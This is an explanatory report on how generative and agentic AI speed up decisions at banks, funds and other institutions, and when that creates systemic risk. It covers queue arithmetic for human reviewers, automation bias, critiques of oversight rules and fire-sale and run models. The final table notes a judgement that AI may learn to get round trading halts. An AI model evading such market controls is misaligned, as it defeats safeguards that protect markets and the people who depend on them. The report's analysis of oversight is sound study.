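# Decision speed and systemic risk in institutions that use generative and agentic AI

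## What faster decisions change, and what makes a risk systemic

Generative AI models produce text, code or other content on request. An AI agent also plans and takes actions through tools or accounts, with limited human involvement at each step. Banks, insurers, courts and public bodies have begun to use these systems to sort documents, draft decisions and, in some cases, carry them out.

Most institutions built their safeguards around people and the pace at which they work. An underwriter rereads a file, a manager signs a payment, or a clerk notices an odd figure. These safeguards depend on a review window, the time in which a person can change or stop a decision before it takes effect. If a machine completes in seconds what used to take days, the review window can disappear without anyone having chosen to remove it.

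That is a problem for the institution and its customers, but it becomes a problem for everyone else only under further conditions. Finance is the best place to study those conditions because it has automated parts of its work for decades. In *AI and Central Banking*, Barr (2025) recalled that fellow US Federal Reserve governor Susan Phillips spoke about AI in consumer loan underwriting as early as 1997.

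### The decision cycle

A decision cycle is a series of seven steps: detect, analyse, propose, review, authorise, execute and correct.

A bakery asks its bank for a loan to buy an oven. The bank detects the application when it arrives through the website. An analyst collects the accounts, bank statements and credit file, works out whether the bakery can repay, and proposes an amount, an interest rate and conditions in a short memo. A colleague reviews the memo against the file and the bank's lending rules, and a manager with authority to lend that sum authorises or refuses the loan. The bank executes the decision by paying out the money or sending a refusal. If a fact later proves wrong, the bank corrects the decision by reopening the refusal, changing the terms or writing off a loss. When people do all this, it takes days or weeks, and the file spends much of that time waiting for someone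 to get to it.

Another example is a fund that holds shares in an airline. The oil price jumps, and the fund's screens flag it. An analyst estimates the effect on the airline's profits, and a trader proposes to sell 200,000 shares. Risk software checks the order against the fund's limits, the portfolio manager authorises it, and a broker's algorithm sells the shares in small pieces over the next hour. Mistakes are harder to correct here than at the bank. The fund can cancel any unsold part of the order. But it can reverse a completed sale only by buying the shares back at the market price at that time, except in the rare cases when an exchange cancels an obvious error.

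Generative AI mainly shortens the analysis and proposal stages. It extracts figures from the bakery's accounts, summarises the news about oil and drafts the memo. An agent removes the hand-offs between people by carrying out its own proposal, so nobody reviews or authorises the individual case. A manager may still have authorised the whole class of cases in advance, such as all loans below a certain sum.

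| Step | Generative AI, with staff in charge | AI agent, within limits set by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sorts incoming documents and news | Monitors continuously and starts the cycle itself |
| Analyse | Takes far less time | Takes far less time, and waits for no request |
| Propose | Drafts the memo or the order | Selects the action |
| Review | Stays with a person, who has more drafts to check | Disappears for the single case, or becomes an automatic check |
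| Authorise | Stays with a person | Moves to the limits that staff set beforehand |
| Execute | Changes little | Follows at once, through the agent's access to accounts |
| Correct | Helps staff to answer complaints | Reverses some actions quickly; staff may learn of the error only afterwards |

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, divides a financial agent into four layers: data perception, reasoning, strategy generation, and execution with control. These correspond roughly to detecting, analysing, proposing and executing. Review has no layer of its own, so somebody has to build whatever review remains into the execution controls.

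Gong also notes that trading firms automated the execution of orders long before language models existed, and that automation is now extending from execution to the whole workflow. For the airline trade, the extra speed comes at the start of the cycle, in interpreting news and choosing a response, where people used to set the pace. The bakery's loan changes in a similar way. Lenders have long used scoring models for small standard loans, but a person still had to read a set of untidy accounts with an explanatory letter.

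Barr said in his speech that decisions based on such models must be "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable", and that developers still struggled to some extent with every item on that list. A bank that cannot reproduce its reasons for refusing the bakery will find it hard to tell whether the refusal was wrong and needs correcting, and harder still to find the other applicants affected by the same mistake.

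### Speed, scale and correlation

Speed is how quickly an institution makes each decision, scale is how many decisions it makes, and correlation is the tendency of decisions to go wrong or change together. AI often increases all three at once, which is probably why people confuse them, but each can occur without the others. A tax authority that sends out millions of assessments once a year has scale without much speed. Ten banks whose credit committees meet monthly and rely on the same forecast of house prices make correlated decisions, even though they make them slowly and infrequently.

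Some arithmetic shows why correlation needs separate treatment. Suppose that a lender makes *n* decisions, that each has a probability *p* of being wrong, and that *ρ* measures the correlation between any two errors, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 that they always occur together. The expected number of errors is *np*, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far the actual number may stray from the expected one, is

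*n* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

If a lender makes 10,000 loan decisions with a 2% chance of error in each, it should expect 200 errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is 14, so even a bad batch will seldom contain more than 240. If the correlation between errors is just 0.05, the standard deviation rises to about 313, and a batch with 500 errors is not unusual. Making more decisions tends to bring the error rate closer to 2% when errors are independent, but with a correlation of 0.05, the rate's standard deviation never falls below about 3 percentage points, however many loans the lender adds.

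The formula does not include time, but speed still matters because it determines how many decisions an institution issues before anyone notices a fault. A lender that makes 10 decisions an hour and discovers an error after three hours has 30 files to reopen. At 1,000 decisions an hour, it has 3,000.

A single model can correlate decisions within a bank, but systemic risk depends on correlation between institutions, and the evidence for that is suggestive rather than firm. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a worldwide survey, 63% of financial firms reported internal workflows built on outside companies' foundation models (large general-purpose models). Some 76% used OpenAI's models and 57% used Google's. Using the same supplier does not prove that firms make similar decisions, because they give the same model different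 data and instructions, and many use it for office work that does not affect markets.

Klement's *The downside of AI for investment analysis* describes an experiment that provides more direct evidence. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, and his colleagues gave seven language models 64 scenarios about a share, varying analysts' opinions, price momentum, valuation and volatility, and asked each model for a fair value. The more capable a model was, the more similar its own answers were across scenarios. Portfolios built on these answers became less volatile as the researchers added shares, but only down to a floor, much as in the loan example. Nobody traded on the answers, however. The measure also compares each model's answers with its own, so it is better evidence about firms that share a model than about firms that use competing ones. For competing models, Klement relies on the plausible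 argument that they should tend to agree because they draw on the same data.

### What makes a risk systemic

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure or shared reaction spreads until a whole system stops doing its job. For the financial system, that job includes making payments, supplying credit and letting people insure against losses. In 2009, the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board gave the G20 governments a definition that also required the potential for serious harm to the wider economy. A large loss alone is therefore not systemic, since a bank can fail and wipe out its shareholders while everyone else's payments go through as usual.

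Failures become systemic through common shocks, contagion and feedback loops, often in combination.

A common shock hits many institutions at once rather than spreading from one to another. Suppose ten banks use the same model to analyse business accounts, and an update makes it assess seasonal income incorrectly. All ten start refusing loans to bakeries in seaside towns on the same morning. The damage comes from the shared model, so it would occur even if each bank took a week over every application, although a slower pace would give the first bank to notice the error a chance to warn the others.

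Contagion spreads through links between institutions, as when one bank cannot repay another, which then cannot pay its own creditors. Faster decisions matter more here because they leave less time for someone to cut the link or supply emergency cash.

In a feedback loop, an action changes conditions in a way that prompts more of the same action. The fund sells its airline shares, and the price falls. The fall triggers loss limits at other funds, which also sell, and the price falls again. The faster such a loop runs, the more times it repeats before a person can intervene.

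Speed alone does not make a risk systemic. A small lender that decides in two seconds, using its own money and a model no other lender uses, may ruin itself and treat its customers badly, but other lenders will still be open. Slow decisions can also create systemic risk. American mortgage lenders in the 2000s took days or weeks to decide on a loan, but lenders, rating agencies and investors all believed that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once, and their losses helped cause the 2008 crisis. Speed can even reduce risk, as when a bank loses less money by blocking a stolen card within a second instead of the next day.

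The danger comes from agents acting both quickly and alike. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) summarises a speech of 16 November 2026 in which Barr made this connection. He warned that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data might respond to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could then disrupt markets more broadly. He added that agents might move customers' deposits faster than banks can respond. Gong reaches a similar position from theory, arguing that the systemic effects depend less on how intelligent the models are than on how institutions distribute, couple and govern their agents. Gong's market model therefore includes how varied the agents are, how closely decisions are linked to execution, and how much supervisors can observe. The model is a theoretical framework, and Gong acknowledges that the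 accompanying study of how markets repriced after announcements about AI agents does not validate all of it.

Losses from a fall in AI share prices or on AI companies' debt are a different risk from those posed by automated decisions, though surveys often group them together. In November 2026, 87% of the Federal Reserve's survey contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, but their worries included AI financing and an earnings slowdown, the broadcaster CNA reported.

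### Tight coupling

Most of the overnight queue at the bakery's bank is waste, but Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, explained why some of it is worth keeping. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he called a system tightly coupled if it has little slack between steps. Steps cannot be delayed, they must follow a fixed order, and staff have few substitutes if something fails. In a loosely coupled system, people have time to notice a fault and find a way around it.

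A loan that people handle is loosely coupled. If the analyst is ill, a colleague takes over. If the credit bureau's computers are down, the file waits until tomorrow. An agent that assesses the accounts, decides and pays out within a minute has no such slack unless its operator adds a delay, a limit or a required approval. The airline trade had little slack to begin with, because a completed sale immediately changes the price for everyone else.

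Perrow expected serious accidents from time to time, however careful the staff, in systems that combine tight coupling with interactive complexity, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. He did not think tight coupling was enough on its own. A dam, for example, is tightly coupled, but its parts interact simply. A university is complex, but so loosely coupled that most of its mishaps do not spread. Perrow also saw a dilemma in managing systems with both properties, because tight coupling calls for central rules that everyone follows at once, while complexity calls for people on the spot who can use their judgement. An institution with many agents faces the same dilemma, since an automatic stop acts quickly enough but cannot assess an unusual case, and an employee who could assess it arrives too late.

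Other researchers found this too gloomy. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and described organisations that ran hazardous, tightly coupled operations for long periods with few serious accidents. They credited training, backup systems and a willingness to let junior staff halt the work. Perrow did not regard the 2008 financial crisis as a normal accident, and in a 2010 essay he blamed executives who had been warned and took the risks anyway. His objection is useful for judging automated systems, because managers decide how much slack to remove and usually have a financial reason to remove it.

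### How far financial firms have adopted agents

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Cambridge survey, in which 52% of financial firms reported actively adopting agentic AI. This includes 29% that were piloting it and 23% at the more mature stages that the survey calls "scaling" and "transforming", so about 56% of adopters were at the pilot stage. Adoption was higher among financial technology companies (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%). TechCentral (2026) repeated the headline figures when it reported on draft guidance about controls on AI agents from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally.

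The 352 firms answered between October 2025 and January 2026, so these figures are already old by the standards of the technology. Participation was voluntary, the firms assessed themselves, and 37% had no more than about 50 employees. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond, and that the totals may hide differences at large or systemically important institutions, which matter most here. More than half of the firms spent under $100,000 a year on AI, which suggests that much of this adoption consists of packaged tools bought from a supplier. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes the 52% as "already experimenting" with agentic AI, which is more cautious than its headline.

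How firms use AI matters as much as how many use it. The survey covered all kinds of AI and included pilots. Process automation was the most common use, at 79%, and four of the top five uses were back-office functions. Fraud detection was at 57% and credit risk modelling at 54%. Errors in credit or fraud decisions reach customers directly, while errors in most back-office work stay inside the firm for a while. Regulators are also behind the firms they supervise, with 20% describing their use of AI as advanced, compared with 40% of firms.

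A fast common reaction could do the most immediate harm in trading, where agents also seem to have made the least progress. According to EconoTimes, Barr said in his November 2026 speech that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. Four days later, St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them employed for a while. Traders have an obvious interest in believing this, but Gong, who does not work on a trading desk, also expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants, monitoring systems and tightly constrained execution tools.

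## Measuring whether human review keeps up

An agent that works as a supervised assistant needs a supervisor with enough time to check its work. At the bakery's bank, a colleague reviews the loan memos, and faster drafting gives that colleague more of them to review. A manager can measure whether reviewers are keeping up, mostly from records the bank's systems already hold.

### What to count

Review capacity is the number of decisions that the available reviewers can examine properly in a given time. Per hour, it is

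*number of reviewers* × 60 ÷ *minutes per case*.

The manager compares this with the number of cases arriving, and then checks what the reviewers achieve.

| Measure | How to get it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cases arriving per hour | Count the cases that reach reviewers, hour by hour | Whether cases have become longer or harder |
| Minutes per case | Record how long each reviewer works on a file | Whether the reviewer was reading |
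| Share examined | Divide the cases that someone checked against the source documents by all cases | How thorough the check was |
| Share changed | Divide the cases that reviewers altered or refused by the cases they examined | Whether the changes were right |
| Share of planted errors caught | Put known errors into the queue and count how many reviewers find | Errors of a kind that nobody thought to plant |

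The share of memos that reviewers change is the easiest of these measures to misread. A share of 1% may mean that the AI is very accurate or that the reviewers are barely looking. Planted errors help to tell the two apart because the manager knows the right answer. Someone outside the review team adds a fault to finished files, such as a turnover figure from the wrong year, and puts the files in the normal queue. The same person withdraws them before any money moves. Airports test X-ray screeners in much the same way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

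A handful of planted cases is too few to show whether review has got worse since last year. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, the catch rate is 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. With 10 planted cases at the same catch rate, the margin is about 25 points.

A reviewer who misses an error may never have seen it, or may have had the right answer and dropped it because the AI disagreed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a method that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012 for isolating the second problem. Reviewers give their judgement before and after seeing the AI's, and the researcher counts how often wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement. This takes extra time, so a bank would probably do it only for a small sample.

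### The queue arithmetic

Suppose that the bank has six reviewers who each take 10 minutes a case. They can handle 36 cases an hour, and 30 arrive. The bank then gives its analysts an AI drafting tool, and arrivals rise to 90 an hour. If nothing else changes, the result is one of the following, or a mixture:

- The reviewers carry on as before, and the backlog grows by 54 cases an hour. After an eight-hour day, 432 cases are waiting, which is 12 hours' work for the whole team.
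- The reviewers look at every case, but for 4 minutes instead of 10.
- The reviewers give 36 cases, or 40%, a full review, and the other 54 go through without one.

To keep the old standard, the bank would need 15 reviewers just to match the arrivals and 18 to keep the same slack. The slack matters because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. Under textbook assumptions about random arrivals and review times, a case waits about 6 minutes on average when 30 arrive an hour. At 34 the wait is about 26 minutes, at 35 it is 55 minutes, and at 36 the queue grows without limit. A team can therefore have long delays while its average workload still looks manageable.

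Shorter or fewer reviews keep the queue short but let more errors through, and these are harder to see than a backlog. Suppose that 2% of memos contain a serious error, whether an analyst or the AI wrote them, and that a reviewer with 10 minutes catches 80% of these. Before the change, the bank missed about 0.12 errors an hour, or one a day. If it now fully reviews a random 40% of cases, it catches only 32% of all errors and misses about 1.2 an hour. Missed errors have risen about tenfold, although the number of cases has only tripled and the AI is as accurate as the analysts.

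Giving every case 4 minutes would be better only if reviewers could still catch more than 32% of errors in that time, and the bank can find this out only by planting errors. It can also improve on the 32% by fully reviewing the riskiest cases instead of a random selection.

### What happened in software teams

Software companies provide the best field evidence because they adopted AI early and record almost every change to their code. A programmer proposes a change by submitting a pull request, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product.

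In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers a target of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

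By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their level in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase to AI, to about 1.46 times on their preferred estimate, which excludes changes that affected the whole company in the same month. But reviewers had to handle the total volume, which had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so counting pull requests understates the extra work.

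All the outcomes in the bank example occurred together. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without commenting. Among changes that received a commented review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The company brought its overall times back down by letting more changes skip commented human review.

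The usual quality figures changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If reviewers had started approving code that obviously broke the product, someone would have had to undo it.

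Merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence that less review did no harm. A merge rate partly measures how strict reviewers are, so it can stay high because they have become lenient. A revert happens only after someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. He and colleagues point out that these figures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that developers may have used AI for the safer changes. Banks have the same difficulty because a bad loan may take years to default and many wrongly refused customers never complain.

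AI may also increase the minutes per case. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. If each round took as long as before, a similar increase at the bank would cut the six reviewers' capacity from 36 cases an hour to about 32, even if the number of cases stayed the same. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Some of that time was probably spent waiting rather than reading.

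If reviewers do not relax their checks to keep up with AI, finished output grows more slowly than the work they have to review. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents increased commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. In four large app stores, more new apps appeared, but total use of new apps did not increase.

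Demirer and his co-authors attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for that work. A simplified, one-stage version of their model shows why this matters. Let *X* be code, *H* the human effort that follows and *Y* finished output, each starting at 1, with equal weights chosen for illustration:

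*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If the amount of code increases to 2.8 times its old level while human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

Review is one of several human stages, and the study does not separate it from testing or deciding what to build. Demirer and colleagues also warn that software is the most advanced use of generative AI, so their figures may not apply elsewhere. But a lender that has paid for fast drafting and sees few extra loans will want to speed up the human review that limits its output, even though that review is there partly to catch mistakes.

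### Whether reviewers catch what they look at

More time would help the six reviewers, but it would not guarantee that they catch errors. Researchers have found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even in trained people who were not obviously rushed.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using and questioning AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%.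 After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did include a no-AI baseline. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy below that baseline.

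Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This experiment and the Pakistani trial used error rates far higher than most institutions would accept, and rarer errors might make reviewers more suspicious or more complacent.

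The experiment closest to the bakery's loan comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Participants were equally likely to follow either AI, even though the researchers told them which kind they had. Human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and some participants overrode it to follow their own preferences. The EU Policy Lab (2025), also part of the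 Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

Carelessness may not fully explain this. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and in the researchers' tests the generic lending model was right about 92% of the time, compared with 85% for the fair one. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Reviewers cannot reliably catch errors if their employer has not defined what counts as an error.

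Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure worsens automation bias, and *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect may depend on the task. The effect of effort is clearer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work. Many review screens create this problem by letting reviewers approve with one click but requiring a written reason for any change. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the difference, but reviews would take longer.

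*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found evidence of automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, whereas five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and an incentive to finish quickly. This is a fair criticism of the older experiments, but it does not explain the results with doctors and radiologists, whose tasks were close to their normal work.

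It is also hard to show that a human reviewer improves on the AI's decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials in which doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better than doctors without it, but took longer and did not necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial of diagnosis, doctors working with AI also did better than those using conventional resources, but not necessarily better than the AI alone. An institution that keeps a human reviewer for accuracy should therefore check whether the reviewer makes its decisions more accurate.

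### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Many laws take the contribution of human reviewers for granted. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement.

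Green argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight that these policies ask of them. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk assessment software, but typically for the worse, for example by detaining defendants it had recommended for release. Green also argues that the rules do harm because everyone assumes that oversight works. An agency can adopt a system that it would not trust without human review, point to the employee who checks it, and blame that employee when the system fails.

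Green is sceptical of using frequent overrides as a test of human review. European and British regulators have warned that if people agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions should count as solely automated. Green replies that if a system needs many overrides to be acceptable, the agency should improve it or stop using it. More recently, he has linked the problem to workload, observing that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*).

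Parts of Green's argument have good replies. He mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening algorithm's errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, shares many of his doubts but argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that careful design can make oversight effective. Operators need enough time to react and real authority to override, and the system should hand over cases it is not equipped to judge. In lending, HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. The bakery's untidy accounts are a good example.

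Another reply, which follows from the queue arithmetic, is that a reviewer who catches a third of the errors is better than none, provided they don't overturn too many correct decisions. Green would answer that this is the wrong comparison, because without the reviewer the agency might have tested the system properly or never bought it. So the disagreement is largely about whether having a reviewer makes everyone else less careful. That surely varies between institutions, and Green's evidence that it happens consists mainly of policies, court decisions and individual scandals rather than measurements.

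Green does not want to leave decisions to machines. He proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they publish evidence that their form of oversight works and obtain democratic approval. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is the kind of evidence he has in mind, or close to it. His criticism of rules that merely require someone to be present is strong, but it applies much less to an institution that has tested its reviewers and acts on the results.

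### Signs of rubber-stamping

A rubber-stamping reviewer approves cases without really examining them. The most familiar sign is a very high approval rate, but this is hard to interpret without an estimate of how often the system is wrong. If 2% of memos contain an error and a good reviewer catches 80% of those, that reviewer will change 1.6% of memos and approve 98.4%. Long runs of approvals are stronger evidence. The same reviewer would approve 200 memos in a row about 4% of the time, and 500 in a row about once in 3,000 times. A manager who sees a run of 500 should look at the files before accusing anyone, since the reviewer may have received easy cases.

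Institutions can also check whether riskier cases get more attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found the opposite in open-source software projects. Most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

Very short review times are stronger evidence that reviewers are not reading what they approve. A 1,000-word memo takes about four minutes to read, so someone who approves it in 20 seconds has not read it or compared it with the accounts. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected through one automated process. A few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide many instant ones, so the manager should look at the fastest tenth of approvals and at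 those in the last hour of a shift. Approval without a comment is weaker evidence, since a simple case may not need one.

The clearest sign that human review is not keeping up is a known fault that reviewers never corrected. Suppose the bank discovers in May that a March update misread seasonal income and wrongly recommended refusing 120 seaside businesses. It can count how many of those recommendations the reviewers overturned at the time. If they overturned none, the review failed, however many minutes they spent on it. The bank should then warn the reviewers about the fault and track their decisions on seasonal cases that arrive before the supplier fixes it. If they still overturn no more recommendations than before, either the warning did not reach them or they are not reading the files.

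## Checking whether fast trading decisions can destabilise a market

A fund might sell its airline shares when the oil price jumps. The sale does little harm if other investors think the shares are now cheap and buy them. But it can start a sell-off if many other funds also sell on the news and the lower price then forces them to sell again.

### How a price fall leads to more selling

Suppose that ten funds trade airline shares with similar AI systems. Each fund holds $100 million of shares, which it bought with $20 million of its own money and $80 million from a lender. The lender insists that the fund's own money stay at or above 20% of the value of the shares. A sell-off could then develop as follows:

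1. The oil price jumps, and all ten systems treat this common signal as bad news for airlines.
2. All ten funds sell a few shares within seconds, when few investors are ready to buy.
3. The share price falls by 2%. Each fund's holding is now worth about $98 million and it still owes $80 million, so its own money is down to $18 million.
4. The lender makes a margin call, a demand that the fund get back to 20%. With $18 million of its own, the fund can hold only $90 million of shares, so it has to sell $8 million's worth.
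5. Between them, the ten funds sell another $80 million of shares. The price falls again, and more margin calls follow.

Each 1% fall in the price forces these funds to sell about 4% of their shares. The total fall depends on how far those sales move the price. If they push it down by another 0.4%, each round of selling is 40% as large as the one before, and the original 2% fall grows to about 3.3%. If they push it down by 0.8%, the fall grows to about 10%. At 1% or more, the rounds stop shrinking, and the selling continues until somebody outside the group buys.

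Similar decisions make this worse because they add sellers and remove buyers. If only one of the ten funds had to sell, total sales would be a tenth as large, and the other nine might buy. In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026), an economist at the London School of Economics, describes institutions that run the same model and sell together, so that nobody buys and the price falls further than the news justifies. The arithmetic above leaves out speed, which matters because outside buyers need time to notice a bargain and find the money for it.

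Some steps in a sell-off are still slow. On Danielsson's timescale, agents react to data within milliseconds or seconds, investors withdraw money from markets over minutes or hours, and margin calls take hours or days. A language model that reads the oil news in a second therefore speeds up the first sales much more than the later ones, unless lenders also automate their margin calls.

Trading can destabilise a market in this way without AI. Danielsson cites October 1987, when computer programs that sold as the market fell contributed to a crash, and August 2007, when funds with the same strategies all tried to exit their positions at once. In *AI and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues summarise their report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system. They list similar models and fast reactions among the features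 of AI that could worsen such episodes, but the list does not measure how strong any of these effects is.

### Danielsson and Uthemann's model

Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada have built a mathematical model of the moment when investors decide whether to get out. They describe it in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), which the *Journal of Financial Stability* accepted in 2025.

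The players are a large number of investors. A share *µ* of them are AI systems and the rest are people. Each investor chooses to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. The strength of the financial system is *θ*, the share of investors whose exit it can withstand. If the share who run reaches *θ*, there is a crisis. The payoffs are:

| | Crisis | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 0 |
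| Stay | −*c* | *b* − *c* |

Here *c* is the cost of keeping the investment, such as interest on a loan, and *b* is the reward if no crisis comes. Suppose *c* is 30 and *b* is 100. An investor who stays gains 70 if no crisis comes and loses 30 if one does.

An investor does better to stay if everyone else stays, and to run if everyone else runs. Economists call this strategic complementarity. Investors therefore have to guess what each other will do. Danielsson thinks this matters little on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, when financial institutions pursue profit, but on the remaining day they care mainly about survival.

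Nobody in the model knows *θ* exactly. Each investor receives a slightly inaccurate private estimate and runs if it is below some cut-off. An investor right at the cut-off cannot tell how many others have received worse estimates, and so treats every share of runners from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The chance of avoiding a crisis is then *θ*, and staying is worth *bθ* − *c* on average. This is zero when

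*θ*\* = *c* ÷ *b*.

In the example, *θ*\* is 0.30, so a crisis occurs if and only if the system cannot withstand the exit of 30% of investors.

Danielsson and Uthemann represent speed as the chance of getting out. AI investors always succeed when they run, while people succeed with probability *p*. The tipping point becomes

*θ*\* = (*c* ÷ *b*) × [(1 − *µ*)*p* + *µ*].

The tipping point is the share of investors whose exit a system must be able to withstand to avoid a crisis. If human investors succeed in 60% of their attempts to sell, the tipping point is 18% in a market without AI, 24% if half the investors are AI systems, and 30% if all of them are. A system that can withstand the exit of 20% of investors would avoid a crisis in the first market but not in the other two. Human investors put less strain on the system because their failed attempts to sell take nothing out of it.

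The expression in square brackets is the average chance of getting out. A market of only quick people would be just as fragile as one of AI systems, so the result is more about easy exit than about AI. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that slower humans make runs started by AI more likely, because slower humans lower the tipping point in the formula. The remark depends on investors racing to leave first, but investors in the model make a single decision, and the model does not include timing.

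The paper's best-known conclusion is that AI will probably calm markets from day to day but make crises worse. The model supports part of this. More accurate private information does not move the tipping point, but it makes investors act together, so fewer of them run needlessly when the system is strong enough and nearly all of them run when it is too weak. But the model contains no prices and no sequence of days, so it cannot show that volatility falls in ordinary times.

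| Conclusion | Basis |
|---|---|
| More accurate information makes investors run together or not at all | Derived |
| Easier exit allows a crisis in a stronger system | Derived, if AI gets out more reliably than people |
| Shared information can make both a run and calm self-fulfilling | Derived in earlier work by Christian Hellwig, but the authors assume that AI increases reliance on shared information |
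| AI calms small shocks and worsens large ones | Judgement, with partial support from the first result |
| Crises take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks | Judgement |
| AI may learn to get round trading halts | Judgement |

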